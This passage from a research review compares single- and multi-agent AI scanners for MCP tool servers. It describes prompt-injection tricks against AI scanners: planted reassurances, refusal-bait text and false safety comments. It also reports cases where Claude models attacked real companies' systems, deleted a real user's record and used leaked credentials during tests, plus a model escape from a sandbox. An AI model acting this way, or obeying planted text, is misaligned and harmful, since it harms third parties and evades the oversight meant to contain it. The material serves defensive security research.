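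Other experiments kept the checking tool the same and found that separate roles did help. *Symbolic Execution Meets Multi-LLM Orchestration* (2026) used language models to prepare incomplete Rust code for KLEE, which explores a program's possible execution paths. Four agents detected the flaws in 26 of 31 files, compared with 16 for one agent, but took 6.8 minutes per file instead of 4.2. The team's main advantage was that 90% of the code it wrote to run the tests compiled, compared with 58% of the single agent's. A single agent with more time to fix its compilation errors might have narrowed the gap.

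*COHORT* (2026) measured the effect of roles separately from that of a critic. Its agents wrote defenses against attacks on simulated company networks, which is a different task from finding flaws.

| | Success rate | Cost per defense | Cost per working defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.7% | $0.09 | $0.84 |
| Several roles | 38.6% | $0.22 | $0.57 |
| Several roles and a critic | 46.7% | $0.47 | $1.01 |

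The last column divides the cost by the success rate, which gives the cost per working defense. Adding roles raised the success rate enough to lower this figure. Adding the critic raised the success rate further but also made each working defense more expensive. The extra expense may still be worthwhile for an audit that runs once before a release.

A comparison can also show no difference between one agent and several because the test never uses their separate roles. In *BACGUARD* (2026), which blocks attempts to bypass access controls, one agent with all the information did exactly as well as two. But fixed rules resolved every incoming request in that comparison without calling a model, so the result is weak evidence on whether two agents are better than one.

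### Stronger models and fixed roles

Better models reduce the need for elaborate designs. When Dhakal and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 in Codex, the success rate rose from 67.3% to 92.3%, a gain much larger than MAPTA's lead over Codex with GPT-5. A pass through the 104 challenges with GPT-5.5 cost about $70, but the agent solved 89 of them for no more than $0.75 each, the spending limit that applied to GPT-5. Some of the improvement could come from the model's familiarity with the public challenges, though the researchers changed the flags.

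Specialized instructions did not help either. Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 challenges in two passes without the two security prompts that Dhakal and colleagues wrote for it, and 68 and 75 with them. Teams may also lose their value as models improve because, according to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, the overhead of coordination outweighs its benefits when a single agent already performs well.

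Single agents have also found flaws in real software. Agarwal cites Google's Big Sleep, which found a flaw in the database program SQLite, and the researcher Sean Heelan, who used OpenAI's o3 to find one in the Linux kernel, with a false positive rate of about 28%. More recent systems are more accurate. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, 94.5% of one system's reports on a production codebase proved true in October 2026. That system used the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro inside a published harness, the software that manages a model's tools and steps. A harness can divide work among agents, so this accuracy doesn't show that separate roles are unnecessary.

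Roles may still be useful when the aim is to cover many possible dangers, as in MCPSafetyScanner's reports. *ThreatForest* (2026) compared how well a ten-stage system and a single agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4.5, listed threats to an application. The staged system covered more threats, but the single agent's individual judgments were stronger. A user who wants a checklist might prefer the staged system's longer report, while a developer who has to act on each entry might prefer the single agent's.

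The auditor in MCPSafetyScanner is harder to justify from this evidence because it mainly contributes outside knowledge. When Peng and colleagues removed the knowledge bases from six systems, three improved clearly, one from a score of 42 to 57. Retrieved material that did not match the target had led the agents to pursue the wrong attacks. Zhu and colleagues' documents did help, but the researchers had hand-picked them for each specialist.

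Researchers could test MCPSafetyScanner directly with fairly little compute, because its scans are so short. They could compare its three agents with a single agent on the same current model and token budget, and run both with and without a step that tries each proof of concept on an isolated copy of the server. Further runs without the auditor or the supervisor would show what each adds. Only the hacker agent looks for attacks, so a version without it would need another agent to do this.

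## Risks created by the auditing agents themselves

An agent that runs its attacks can damage the server it tests, expose the tester's passwords or attack someone else's system. An attacker can write text that misleads even an agent that only reads code.

### Text written for the scanner

A scanner based on a language model reads a server's tool descriptions, code comments and responses. A malicious developer controls all of these and can use them for prompt injection against the scanner.

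Malware authors have already tried to persuade AI scanners that malicious code is safe. Koi Security found an example in a package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The package posed as a plugin for checking code, but it sent the user's environment variables to the attacker. The attacker had also included a line, which the program never used, to assure any AI reading the code that it was legitimate. The Hacker News (2025) reported 18,988 downloads. Koi Security does not know whether the line deceived any scanner, but its own scanner flagged the package because of it.

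A later attack aimed to stop the analysis altogether. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious npm package that opened with text on a subject that AI models refuse to discuss. Cohen gave the file to several models. Claude refused in every setup, and Gemini refused when he called it from a program but not in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read to the end and identified both the malware and the planted text. A scanner that treats a refusal as "nothing found" would let this package through. Cohen recommends sending refused files to static analysis, an isolated test machine or a person, and treating the planted text as a warning sign.

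Similar attacks have been reported in a campaign that included malicious Python packages with names suggesting MCP software. The security company Corgea (2026) warned of these packages in June 2026, and another company, Zscaler, lists prompt injection against AI scanners among the campaign's techniques.

AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner, has two layers of defense. In the first, Yang and colleagues instruct the agent to treat files and tool responses as data, and never to let them change the audit plan, suppress a finding or end the scan. In the second, the software around the model adds tool results to the agent's history only as material to analyze, so a result cannot directly create a task or end the scan. The file-reading tool also blocks access to anything outside the project being scanned.

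The second layer doesn't protect the model's judgment. The agent decides when a stage is complete and whether code is dangerous, so misleading text can still cause a wrong verdict. Yang and colleagues describe the path check only for the file-reading tool, but the agent can also run shell commands, which may let it bypass the limit on file access.

They give no figures on how well these defenses work, but tests of other systems suggest that instructions alone offer weak protection. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) added false safety claims to the comments in vulnerable code and revised the claims after each failure. They tested four detectors based on language models, including VulTrial, the mock court of agents. Each detector missed between 91% and 100% of the flaws it had previously found.

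The researchers then tried several defenses:

- Telling the detector to distrust comments barely helped three of the four detectors, which still missed 94% to 99% of the flaws. The fourth missed 42%.
- Having the detector first analyze the code without comments, in a separate step, stopped every attack on one detector and about half on two others. VulTrial still missed 96%, because its later agents could overturn the first analysis.
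- Using another model to remove claims that the code could not support reduced the attacks' success to under 3% on all four.

The last result may be too favorable, since the researchers did not revise the comments to get past the filter. A tool-server scanner also can't discard suspicious text, because it has to read tool descriptions to find tool poisoning. It could instead have one model check the descriptions while another analyzes the code without them. Evidence from a running server is harder to falsify with comments. VIPER-MCP's hooks, for example, record a dangerous call regardless of the comments around it.

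Stricter instructions can protect an agent from hostile text, but they can also stop it from completing harmless requests. *CARI* (2026) tested coding agents with hostile text in test failures and error messages. With a general warning about such text, 94.7% of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. A policy that restricted specific actions, such as reading secrets or sending data out, cut this to 6.0%, but the agent then completed only 60.7% of comparable harmless requests, down from 100%. The same policy would be hard to apply to a hacker agent, whose job includes attempting some of those actions.

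### Tests with real effects

An agent may have to delete a record to find out whether a tool can delete records without permission. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company's application for its practice target. While looking for a hidden piece of information, the model called the application's account-deletion function and probably deleted a real user's record.

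AI-Infra-Guard uses marker strings in its leak tests to protect real secrets, but some tests can still do harm. For example, if the auditor tests an email tool with a marker string, the recipient still gets an email.

A safer approach is to run a copy of the server on an isolated machine with test accounts and invented data. Some of the proofs of concept that Zha and colleagues ran in isolation create a harmless marker file to show that an attack worked without damaging anything.

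Secrets need separate protection because the model often runs on another company's computers. With MCPSafetyScanner, that company is OpenAI. If the hacker agent called the Everything server's tool for printing environment variables, its next request would normally send OpenAI any keys that the configuration file had given that server.

Zha and colleagues used the program GitLeaks to search code for passwords and keys before sending the code to a model. This reduces the risk from secrets written in the code, but it can't catch a key that appears only when the server runs. Testers should use fake keys in live tests, or temporary keys with few permissions.

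Scanners can also leak their own credentials. In another test that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes all were security companies' scanners, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them. Despite the isolation, one scanner leaked its access credentials during the installation, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

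Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends keeping API keys outside the test environment. A small program outside that environment can add the key to each model request, so hostile code inside never has access to the key.

### Attacks on the wrong target

Anthropic's September report covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic also had not specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

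- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its intended target. It then found a real company with almost the same name and attacked its application. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published the PyPI package because it expected the fictional company's computers to install it.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down on schedule. It broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped after it recognized a real company's name.
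- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's computer.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases mainly as operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that everything they found was part of the exercise. After further study, Anthropic concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Separate copies of Mythos 5 examined the results of the model's actions one at a time and judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the test, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs after only about 1% of its actions. A tester therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that it has left the test environment.

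Anthropic also replayed parts of the tests with small changes. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before an action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unchanged replays. Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but a notice on the system prohibiting access reduced the rate to about 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

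These results suggest that a hacker agent needs explicit limits, repeated often. Anthropic recommends wording them as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false. A network rule that allows connections only to the server under test is stronger, since it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. But isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems.

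Anthropic also advises testers to confirm that a task has a solution, because agents that get stuck tend to look for other targets. Security auditors can't follow this advice, since the point of an audit is to find out whether a flaw exists. If the server has no flaw, a hacker agent told to find one has an impossible task. The agent therefore needs permission to finish with no findings and a working command to do so. When Anthropic gave the internal research model such an option shortly after its target had shut down, the model ended the task in every replay.

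Another agent can supervise the attacker, but it should not rely on the attacker's explanations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior in tests. MCPSafetyScanner's supervisor does not do this kind of monitoring.

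The comparison with server audits has limits. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could attack, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work without the usual safeguards against misuse. Scans by MCPSafetyScanner and VIPER-MCP are far shorter, and VIPER-MCP looks only for specific flaws in one server. Such cases also appear to be rare, since a search of about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training found no others of similar severity.

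Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A hacker agent does have such instructions, so this is less reassuring for auditing. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the first three cases, but testers who want working exploits often seek models with fewer restrictions. Newer models have improved but are still not fully reliable. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

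### Permission and disclosure

Opus 4.7 assumed it was allowed to attack the real company partly because it could reach the company's system from the test network. A person scanning the internet for tool servers could make the same mistake, because a server without a login accepts requests from strangers even if its owner has not agreed to an attack.

Zha and colleagues avoided this problem by examining copies of public code and sending nothing to live servers. But a tester's own copy can still pass requests to someone else's service. For example, a local Slack server with a real access token sends its messages through Slack, so permission to test the local program doesn't cover everything the test may affect.

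For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla tested live servers because copies don't show how operators have configured them. He tried to limit the harm, for example by keeping no data from a database his test exposed. But if a test had damaged a server, its operator and users would have suffered the consequences.

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes MCPSEC, a system that looks for some flaws without contacting the server. It reads only tool descriptions to find tools that could pass an outsider's text to the model. It missed one of 95 tools with confirmed flaws of this kind. Confirming a suspected flaw can still require a test, and the researchers left some tools unconfirmed for ethical or practical reasons.

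Once a tester has confirmed a flaw, the developer needs time to fix it before attackers learn the details. *Exposed by Design* used a 90-day confidentiality period. Zha and colleagues reported their confirmed findings to the developers and to the directories that list the servers. If they had sent all of SCAN-MCP's reports, developers would have had to sort through thousands of untested warnings.

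When a test harms someone, the tester should notify the victim promptly, whether or not a fix is ready. Anthropic notified the three organizations covered in its first report three days before publishing it. The two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

Giving the developer advance notice makes little sense if the developer is the attacker. In that case, the tester should warn the registry and the users, but the registry also has to act. In February 2024, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation identified an early version of the npm package with the planted line as malicious. Nearly two years later, Koi Security found that npm had not removed any version and that vulnerability databases still listed only the old one, so developers who installed the latest version got no warning.
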